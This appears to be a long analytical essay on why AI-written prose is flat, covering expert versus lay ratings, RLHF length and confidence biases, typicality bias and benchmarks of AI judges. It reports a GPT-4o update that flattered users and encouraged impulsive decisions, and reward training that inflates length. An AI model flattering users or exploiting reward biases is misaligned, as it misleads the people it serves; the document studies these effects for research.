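The experts rated the prose of prompted AI poorly, but the lay readers favoured it, so a reward model would have learned to mark this prose up or down depending on which group's labels it was trained on. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's prose, though the experts' preference was modest, between about 52% and 63% allowing for the margin of error.

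The groups differed partly because they reacted differently to recognisably artificial prose. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it, but this made little difference to lay readers. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between detection and the experts' choices before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards, so most of what bothered the experts remains unidentified.

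The experts also agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For judgements of quality on the prompted pairs, kappa was 0.41 for the experts and 0.08 for the lay readers. If chance agreement is 50%, these values correspond to agreement rates of about 70% and 54%. (The experts' rate rises to about 77% after allowing for how often they all chose the human text.) At 54% agreement, even a perfect judge of lay taste would match a single lay reader's choice at most 64% of the time.

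The Spearman–Brown formula, with kappa used as the correlation, gives a rough estimate of how many readers each pair needs. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes six experts or 46 lay readers. The experts earned $7.50 per quality comparison, so six cost $45. The lay readers earned about $15 an hour, so 46 would cost $69 if each comparison took six minutes. When the buyer wants to measure expert taste, experts can therefore be cheaper for a given reliability, even though they cost more per hour.

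Training may not explain the gap. The researchers excluded lay readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two 450-word excerpts take more than three and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so some of the remaining readers may have skimmed. The experts had studied at similar programmes and may belong to one school of thought in Diederich's sense. Their ability to spot AI text can't be the only reason they agreed, because their kappa rose to 0.67 on the fine-tuned pairs, where the AI text was hard to recognise.

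### Short excerpts and whole stories

In March 2026 *The New York Times* ran a quiz that asked readers which of two short passages read better. More than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz to support their findings. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the AI passages, working from each human passage and an instruction to "craft its own version using its own voice".

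The results varied widely between passages. An online essay, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, lists them for all five pairs. Claude beat the astronomer Carl Sagan by 65% to 35% and lost to the novelist Hilary Mantel by 44% to 56%. The pairs with Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin and Elizabeth Bishop were all within two points of even. The AI's average across the five pairs is about 51%, so the 54% total probably reflects a different date or way of counting. Without the Sagan pair, the average falls to 48%. A crowd of 86,000 is large enough to measure the result for each pair to within a fraction of a point, but five pairs are too few to show whether readers prefer AI prose in general.

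The essay also gives an example of disagreement between two readers who had both read slowly and could point to the words that persuaded them. Its author admires Mantel's passage because each sentence justifies the one before, and complains that none of the seven sentences in Claude's version justifies any other. A commenter found the same seven sentences "really good" because they are about writing letters with several meanings and have several meanings themselves.

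Many critics objected that such passages are too short. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) notes that isolated passages don't require sustained coherence and predicts that longer ones will favour human writers for now. The writer Ben Mauk makes the same objection to Chakrabarty's study in *a simple question about ai and art*. Mauk argues that nobody goes to a bookshop to buy a paragraph of Han Kang, and that a model should be judged on whether it can carry characters and a plot through a whole story. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that an excerpt is a fair sample of voice and style because a writer must sustain both across any longer work. That is reasonable for style, but readers can't tell from an excerpt whether a story's ending follows from its opening.

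A Villanova University study tested complete stories with 1,682 readers, using three by human authors and three versions that an AI generated from them (新京报, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers struggled to tell the two kinds apart and often rated the AI versions higher, until they learned who had written them. This weakens the claim that AI prose appeals only in fragments. It doesn't answer Mauk's question about plot, because the AI worked from a human story each time. The sample is also very small again, with only three pairs of stories.

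The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people who take quizzes that compare human and AI writing may first guess which text is human and then prefer it for that reason. If they wrongly take smooth prose as a sign of a human author, they will choose the AI text while trying to choose the human one. Read also points out that the quizzes closely resemble the comparisons used in RLHF, so models have in effect been trained for them. Guesses about authorship are less of a problem when raters supply training labels, because they usually know that both texts come from a model.

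### Quick votes and slow reading

Public leaderboards collect far more preferences than any of these studies. On LMArena, the best known, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Surge AI built its writing leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*, in opposition to this method, with the slogan "Hours, Not Seconds". Its judges are experienced writers, including professional screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy editors. In more than 5,000 blind comparisons, they scored each text overall and on eight qualities, such as coherence and humour, and explained their choices. The prompts include bedtime stories, emails to landlords and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry.

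Surge AI argues that LMArena's users often spend only a few seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose, punchy phrases and polished formatting over coherence and restraint, which take longer to notice. In one story, a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair, an inconsistency that a reader who skims will miss. Another prompt asked for a story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model's story opened with four metaphors in five sentences and continued for years after college, covering a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. The judge objected to both the metaphors and the late ending, but only someone who read the whole story would notice the second problem.

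Surge sells human ratings and other training data to AI developers, so it profits if they distrust quick votes. Its evidence that slow reading helps consists of well-chosen examples. Hemingway-bench differs from quick votes in both reading time and who the readers are, so it can't separate the two effects. A proper test would give the same pairs to experts and lay readers, with some in each group reading quickly and others slowly.

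Even careful professionals don't separate the best models very clearly. In a 2026 version of the ranking, Claude Fable 5 leads with 1,118 points and Gemini 3.6 Flash follows with 1,075. The margins of error all overlap for the 13 models from second place to joint twelfth.

### Whose taste should the labels represent?

A reward model gives each text one score, so a developer has to decide whose preferences that score should represent, and pooling everyone's labels is one such decision. In the prompted half of Chakrabarty's study, 19 lay readers and three experts judged each pair. When all votes count equally, 53% favour the AI excerpt, which in the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of about 0.13. The experts' votes alone would put it about 1.02 points behind. Pooling would largely hide the experts' preference because there were fewer of them.

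There is an obvious case for using average taste as the standard for a widely used chatbot, since most of its users are lay readers. But average taste takes many labels to measure, and it may turn out to be a preference that few readers hold strongly. For example, a 57% majority in favour of prompted AI prose doesn't mean that anyone would choose to read a book of it.

Experts notice faults that lay readers overlook or tolerate, and a stable score takes fewer expert readers than lay readers. The case for following experts is that some of these faults, such as a continuity error in which a chair appears from nowhere in a story, would bother lay readers too once somebody pointed them out. The case is weaker where experts just have different tastes. A dense or difficult passage may please an MFA graduate but put off the person who asked for it, and experts from other schools of thought might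 not like it either.

The remaining option is to pick one reader with good judgement and train on that person's taste. This removes disagreement between readers, so the only noise left in the labels comes from the reader's changes of mind. It also keeps strong and unusual preferences that averaging would weaken, but other people may not share them. A model that perfectly learned the taste of one typical reader from Diederich's study would agree with another such reader about which of two essays was better only about 60% of the time.

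## Why does training on human ratings produce flat prose?

So many AI texts are weak in the same ways because most raters share certain tastes, which averaging over more raters doesn't remove. Disagreement between raters makes labels noisy, but it doesn't explain these shared weaknesses. If half the raters liked long answers and the other half liked short ones, their tastes would cancel out, and the reward model wouldn't learn to favour either.

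Collecting more ratings makes a reward model learn the raters' shared biases more reliably. Suppose two stories are equally good, but a shared taste for length gives the longer one 55% of the votes. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the preference could easily be chance. With 10,000 votes, the margin is one point, and the reward model reliably learns to score the longer story 0.20 higher. The writer model can then raise its score much more easily by adding a paragraph than by improving the ending.

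### Length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model to answer open-ended questions, using a reward model fitted to human preference pairs. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and its average reward rose by 0.82. The researchers then grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. Within the bins, the reward rose by 0.02, or 2% of the total gain. This figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, gains within the bins made up 15% of the total.

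The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they rated the longest of eight answers from the untrained model no better than its usual answers.

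Raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model magnified that preference, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the preference pairs so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what it had learned from people's choices was to score longer text higher. The researchers tried several corrections for length during reinforcement learning, but answers still grew longer than before training.

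### Confidence

Readers notice a confident tone at once, but checking a fact takes work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors raters find. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. One group of crowd workers marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and the researchers checked a subset of the texts for errors themselves.

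The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text sounded sure of itself. They also thought that the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. (Cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

Ratings of assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, but that does not easily explain why raters missed errors. The evidence that training passes this bias on to models is weaker because it comes from a single model. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality.

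### Flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and within days it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Such votes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

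The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", and several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. More votes of the same kind would probably have produced the same result, because the problem was what users tended to reward. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes.

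### Familiarity

Length, confidence and flattery can spoil a single text, and raters' taste for the familiar also makes a model's texts resemble one another. Psychologists have found that people tend to like and trust material that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters therefore favour typical text, a tendency they call "typicality bias".

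Researchers tested whether raters prefer typical text by using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by computing the probability that a pretrained model would write it. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings, with both of the pretrained models they used. Some of this may reflect quality, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may also be more probable.

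The mathematics of RLHF explains how a slight preference for typical text could have a large effect. Suppose the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is its true quality plus a bonus for being probable:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y|x)

Here q is the quality, π₀(y|x) is the answer's probability before reinforcement learning, and α is the strength of the bias. When training includes a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Substituting the biased reward gives

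π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(x, y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Their new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to a power greater than 1, which widens every gap between them.

Imagine that a model is finishing a paragraph about a family that has moved out of its home, and that three sentences would work equally well:

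- A: The house had never felt so quiet.
- B: Four dents in the carpet marked where the piano had stood.
- C: Nobody had thought to cancel the milk.

Suppose the model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that β is 0.1.

| Strength of bias (α) | Raters who would choose A over C | Model writes A | Model writes B | Model writes C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 78% | 17% | 5% |
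| 0.5 | 61% | 95% | 4% | under 1% |

In the middle row, raters choose A over C only 55% of the time, a bias that would be hard to spot in any one person's labels. After training, the model writes A 78% of the time and C only 5%. A weaker drift penalty makes the imbalance worse, and lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise A's share to 92%. Without the bias, training would leave the three shares unchanged.

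The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate α at about 0.6, but they fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 20-token sentence, their estimate would correspond to an α of about 0.03, which would raise A's share in this example only to about 55%. The effect would be stronger for real sentences, which differ in probability far more than these three.

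When the researchers asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, they got the same pun about a mugging every time. They then asked for five jokes at once, with a probability for each. Asking this way raised the average variety score from 30 to 62.5 for jokes and from 22 to 35 for stories, where 100 is the greatest possible variety. The models could evidently still produce varied answers, but didn't do so in response to ordinary requests.

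This remedy is weak evidence for the theory, because asking for five jokes without probabilities already raised the score to 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also reports that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers at once, and sometimes worked worse.

Other evidence does link the loss of variety to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that variety survived imitation training and fell when preference training began. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all meant essentially the same thing for 40–79% of the questions in one test. But raters aren't the only source of repetition. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

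Better reward models wouldn't remove typicality bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would also capture their taste for conventional answers, and more preference data wouldn't change this. The labels from pairwise comparisons also contain no penalty for an overused ending, because a rater who reads two stories can't tell that thousands of other users have received the same one.

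### What the resulting prose is like

Readers often call bad AI writing "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word. They sorted the answers into seven kinds of fault: irrelevance, low information density, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read short answers to search queries and news articles, some written by people and others by models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. The copy-editors judged whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

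Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with another's, but the editors barely agreed on which texts were slop. Their kappa values were between −0.12 and 0.11, close to chance. These values are low partly because kappa tends to fall when one label is much less common than the other, but a measure that corrects for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

Texts with more marked passages were more likely to receive the label. Across the collection, irrelevance was the strongest predictor, followed by low density and unsuitable tone. One would expect training that rewards length to produce irrelevance and low density, though the study didn't trace any fault to its cause. In the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. A single score for "good writing" would hide this difference between kinds of text.

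Vocabulary is a more familiar sign of AI prose. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports linguists' evidence that ChatGPT overuses semi-formal words such as "delve", "resonate" and "commendable".

Newer models have a different problem, which human ratings don't readily explain. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models chatted with a simulated user, fixed bugs in code and wrote school essays. The researchers counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading:

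- nouns used as verbs ("calendar it")
- long strings of nouns ("horror movie soundtrack generator")
- verbs for living things with lifeless subjects (a conversation that is "eating its own tail")
- relative clauses without "that" ("the job you hate")
- long distances between grammatically related words
- rare combinations of words.

One study compared models' texts with human writing and with paraphrases made by translating each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes rarer in the paraphrase, the meaning didn't require it. All nine leading models used rare word combinations and inanimate grammatical subjects more often than people did. Most also used the difficult features more often than their paraphrases did, especially in chat and coding.

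Translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so translating any text should produce some of this difference. But the differences in rare word combinations were small or absent for the older Llama models and for the base version of Olmo, an open model, so translation alone can't explain them. Within the Olmo family, the differences were larger in the instruction-trained model than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model. The researchers measured features of the texts but not how well people understood them.

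Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training with verifiable rewards. A program that checks a mathematical answer gives no credit for a readable explanation, and limits on text length favour compression. They tested part of this idea on a small model that turned lists of facts into sentences. The model received a reward for each correct sentence and a small penalty for each token. Both "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" counted as correct. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, it learned to omit "that" in over 98% of cases. It also began to drop the word from constructions it hadn't been trained on, such as "so that". People use both forms and tend to include "that" when the next words are hard to predict.

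The experiment shows a possible mechanism in a very small model, and the habit hardly spread to less closely related constructions. It doesn't establish that developers of large models caused the problem this way. But it offers an explanation for how AI prose can be both padded and cramped, because human ratings can favour answers with too many sentences while other training makes each sentence too dense.

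### Low priority as a rival explanation

Models' prose might also be flat because developers don't think better prose is worth the trade-offs. Lambert, who trains language models, makes this case in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. Preference training balances many goals, such as helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is seldom the main one. Developers design a few predictable personalities for the average user, which suppresses quirks. They also train models not to express strong opinions, though Lambert thinks the best writing needs them.

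Lambert also argues that no developer will give up skill in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because those skills make more money. One example is GPT-4.5, which wrote somewhat better prose than its rivals, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and uneconomic. The example is ambiguous, since it mainly shows that this model was expensive to run. Users praised Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models for their creative writing, and Lambert attributes its quality to careful work on data or training. This suggests that developers can improve a model's prose if they make the effort.

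Poor measurement could also be a cause, even if Lambert's explanation is right. Style is hard to measure, so it is less likely to get attention, and raters paid per item have a reason to pass over rich, complex answers that take longer to read. Lambert adds that polished literary prose would be worse for most of his uses of AI, so customers may want some of the flatness.

The journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and data labellers for an essay in *The Atlantic*. Her summary, *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (Sun, 2026), gives three reasons why LLMs write badly: good writing is hard to evaluate, it isn't a business priority, and it requires life experience. She came to think that evaluation might be the easiest problem to fix. One person who evaluated writing for the data company Scale AI had to count exclamation marks to judge tone and grade fan fiction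 on its "factuality". Sun points out that nothing stops AI companies from asking better writers to draft the criteria. If she is right, evaluation is poor partly because companies don't prioritise good writing.

### Telling poor measurement from low priority

The two explanations predict different results from giving the existing human ratings of writing more weight in training. The prose should improve if low priority is the main problem, but padding, unearned confidence and flattery should increase if the main problem is poor measurement. A developer could test this with four copies of the same model, training two on ordinary ratings and two on the judgements of careful expert readers. In each pair, writing would get low weight for one copy and high weight for the other. Experts who hadn't supplied any of the ratings or judgements used in training would then compare the results without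 knowing which copy wrote what.

Some evidence favours the measurement explanation. Singhal and colleagues trained a model on human preferences with no competing goal in mathematics or coding, yet nearly all of its measured improvement came from longer responses. When OpenAI gave users' votes more influence over GPT-4o, the model became more flattering. In both cases, stronger training to please people amplified the flaws in how their approval was measured.

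The Olmo comparison somewhat supports the idea that training for other goals interferes with writing, since the hard-to-read features were most common in the reasoning model. A better test would add mathematics and coding to a model's training in stages, keep the writing reward fixed, and have readers judge the prose at each stage.

Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on complete books, and expert readers preferred its prose to human writing. The fine-tuning used no ratings and had no goal other than prose, so it removed both suspected causes at once and the result can't show which one matters. The result does count against Sun's third cause, at least for short excerpts where a detailed outline supplies the events, because the model improved without gaining any experience of life.

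Progress between recent models is also hard to interpret without knowing how developers achieved it. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower for hard-to-read features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and eight of the differences were larger than the margin of error. This improvement would support the low-priority explanation if Anthropic gave more weight to a measure of clarity it already had, and the measurement explanation if it first had to collect better judgements of clarity.

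## How often do AI judges and reward models agree with human readers?

Given two creative texts, AI judges and reward models pick the one that human readers preferred about 50% to 80% of the time, where 50% is chance. The rate depends heavily on who supplied the labels, how researchers selected the pairs, and whether people or models wrote the texts. Because readers disagree with each other, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

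Agreement is much higher on simpler questions about a story's features, which are much easier than choosing the better of two complete stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on 100 stories, labelled for features such as completeness, genre and tone. The judge agreed with the combined human labels 89.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 91.6% of the time.

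### Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. Each pair consists of two human-written stories for the same prompt, and the one with more votes is labelled as preferred. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and its stories average 550 words. Another 43,827 pairs of older stories serve as training data for reward models.

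Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers controlled for other factors. Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner was posted after the loser. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story won 65.25% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

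These controls mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs, with no control for posting time, reached 65% on the test. A second version, trained on 1.03 million pairs that controlled for posting time but not for length, reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Both did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten untrained AI judges, agreeing with the votes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 58%. The best trained reward models reached 78%, although they were only about the size of Llama 3.1 8B. All ten untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Trained models have hardly improved since. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a judge about four times the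 size of the earlier reward models on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

An AI judge that often agrees with Reddit votes may not have good literary judgement. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. Some of their prompts asked the AI judges which story would get more votes, rather than which was better.

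### How a judge can score well without judging quality

LitBench controls for length, which stops a poor judge from looking good by picking the longer text. Without that control, a judge that can only spot obvious errors and count words could score well by choosing the text with fewer errors, or the longer one if neither has any.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs. In 400 of them, one text contains an obvious error, and readers prefer the other text 95% of the time. The remaining 600 pairs contain no errors, and readers prefer the longer text 65% of the time. The judge agrees with readers on 380 pairs in the first group and 390 in the second.

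| Test set | Pairs | Correct choices | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,000 | 770 | 77% |
| Only pairs without errors | 600 | 390 | 65% |
| Only pairs without errors, balanced for length | 420 | 210 | 50% |

The last row keeps all 210 error-free pairs in which the shorter text won, and an equal number in which the longer text won. Every row uses the same judge. On the full test, the judge looks about as good as LitBench's trained reward models, even though it can't distinguish an interesting story from a dull one.

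### Pairs without obvious errors

WritingPreferenceBench, the test set from *Beyond Correctness*, is designed to remove both shortcuts. It has 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the original texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. The researchers also excluded pairs with large differences in length. The labels come from the trained annotators described earlier.

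On these pairs, four reward models that output a score directly averaged 52.7%, and 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models from the RM-R1 family, which write out their reasoning first, averaged 64.6% across English and Chinese. The paper contrasts the two lower averages with 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but that figure comes from only one of the three, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. That model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. A later table in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives 44.7% for RRM-7B, another reward model that reasons first.

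Some AI judges did fairly well, even though the average was lower. On the English pairs, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. With 1,200 pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so Doubao and Gemini clearly beat chance.

The average for direct-scoring reward models is less trustworthy. One of the four, AceMath, is designed for mathematics. Its published English results also exactly match those of a much larger model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which suggests a copying error.

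On the annotators' scale from 0 to 3, the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6. Most of the judges therefore missed differences that looked large to trained readers.

The length matching is also looser than it sounds. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790 words. A preference for longer texts should have helped a judge on these pairs and may explain part of the 81.8%. Comparing that figure with the score of a judge that always picks the longer text would show how much.

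### Expert labels and an AI detector

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 judgements. Experts labelled four of the datasets, and the fifth uses votes from visitors to LMArena. The researchers tested AI judges, a reward model trained on editors' changes to AI drafts, and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector.

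| Dataset | Texts compared | Pairs | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 1,120 | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI, or two AI | 144 | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP-test | AI drafts and expert edits | 1,206 | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human | 300 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 47.3% |
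| LM Arena (public votes) | Two AI | 1,959 | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | 4,729 | 40.9% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 65.0% |

A high average score does not prove that a judge can assess writing quality. Pangram, an AI detector, only estimates whether a model wrote a text, yet it scored slightly higher on average than o3, the best untrained judge. Its perfect score on Synthetic Mirror implies that the human text was the right answer in every pair, so recognising AI prose was enough. On Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, Pangram scored close to chance. GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror because it nearly always chose the AI text. The next section examines this preference for AI prose.

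The average also gives the 144 pairs in Art or Artifice as much weight as the 1,959 from LM Arena. If every pair counts equally, the reward model's score falls from 74.3% to about 70%, and o3's from 64.3% to about 58%.

Giving GPT-4o five worked examples raised its average from 40.9% to 54.3%, but adding more did not raise it further. GPT-4o and o3 are old models, so these scores reflect judges from 2024 and 2025, not current ones.

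### Choosing the best of four stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a test in which the judge picks the best of four stories for the same prompt, so guessing would score 25%. Most of its 1,133 sets contain only AI stories, but about 250 of the prompts also have a human-written one.

Four AI models did much of the labelling. They scored the stories, and people then checked the ranking that most of the models agreed on. When the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. People who see a proposed ranking may accept it too readily, so the labels are probably biased towards the models' rankings.

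GPT-4o was the best untrained judge, with 66.3%. This looks worse than Claude's 73% on LitBench, but picking one story from four is harder than picking one from two. The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to four texts. If the best story has strength s and each of the other three has strength 1, then

chance of picking the best of four = s / (s + 3)

chance of picking it from a pair = s / (s + 1)

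A score of 66.3% implies that s is about 5.9, which corresponds to about 86% on pairs. Xia and colleagues' own reward model scored 75.0%, which corresponds to 90%. These conversions are rough because they assume that the three losing stories are equally good. The agreement is high partly because AI models drafted many of the labels. AI models also labelled about half of the pairs on which Xia and colleagues trained their reward model.

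Other reward models did very badly. The one that averaged 74.3% on the Writing Quality Benchmark scored 24.0%, no better than guessing, and QRM, a general-purpose reward model, scored 14.9%. A score that far below chance means QRM systematically gave higher scores to the stories labelled as worse.

Xia and colleagues also ran a test that used only human labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and annotators ranked them. Different reward models then each selected one story per prompt. The story selected by the researchers' own model ranked lower than a rival's in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence that the model learned something about readers' tastes, though it shows only that the model did better than other reward models.

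### Newer judges and the order of the texts

The newest scores come from LongJudgeBench, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built for *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Its texts average more than 9,000 tokens and include research reports, scientific surveys, mathematical and other reasoning, medical reviews and creative writing. The creative-writing part uses 263 pairs sampled from WritingPreferenceBench, in English and Chinese.

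Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts in opposite orders. If a judge picks the first text both times, it has changed its mind about which text is better, and its choice depends on position. Such a pair always gives one right answer and one wrong answer. If a judge's verdict flips on a share f of the pairs, and it is right on a share c of the others, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f) × c

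Rearranging gives the accuracy on pairs where the verdict stays the same:

c = (accuracy − f/2) / (1 − f)

The first two columns of figures below are the published results, and the third comes from this formula.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Verdict flips with order | Accuracy when the verdict is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
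| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 did no better than chance, within a margin of error of about six points. Newer and generally more capable judges didn't score higher than Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model. The strongest models available at the end of 2026 weren't among these judges and might do better.

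A consistent judge is not necessarily an accurate one. Kimi-K2.6 rarely changed its verdict when the texts swapped places, but its stable verdicts matched the annotators' only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs, yet it agreed with the annotators on 72% of the rest. Someone using DeepSeek as a judge could run each pair in both orders and discard those with conflicting verdicts. This would improve the labels but leave only 38% of the pairs, probably the ones where the difference in quality is clearest.

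A test that shows each pair in only one order can give a misleading score, especially if the better text often comes first. Fein and colleagues avoided this on LitBench by averaging their untrained judges' results over both orders.

Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score on the creative pairs from 52.7% to 57.2%, but changed no other judge's score by more than about a point. Criteria are easier to write down for a research report than for a good poem, and on one set of research reports rubrics raised the judges' average from 55% to 71%. Longer texts didn't make the judges less accurate on creative writing, and some did better on the longer pairs.

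### Genre

Reported differences between genres can be very large, but many of them come from tiny samples. In *Beyond Correctness*, one reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another scored 81.8%, which is two and nine correct answers out of 11 pairs. A judge that guessed at random would get at most two or at least nine right about once in 15 attempts.

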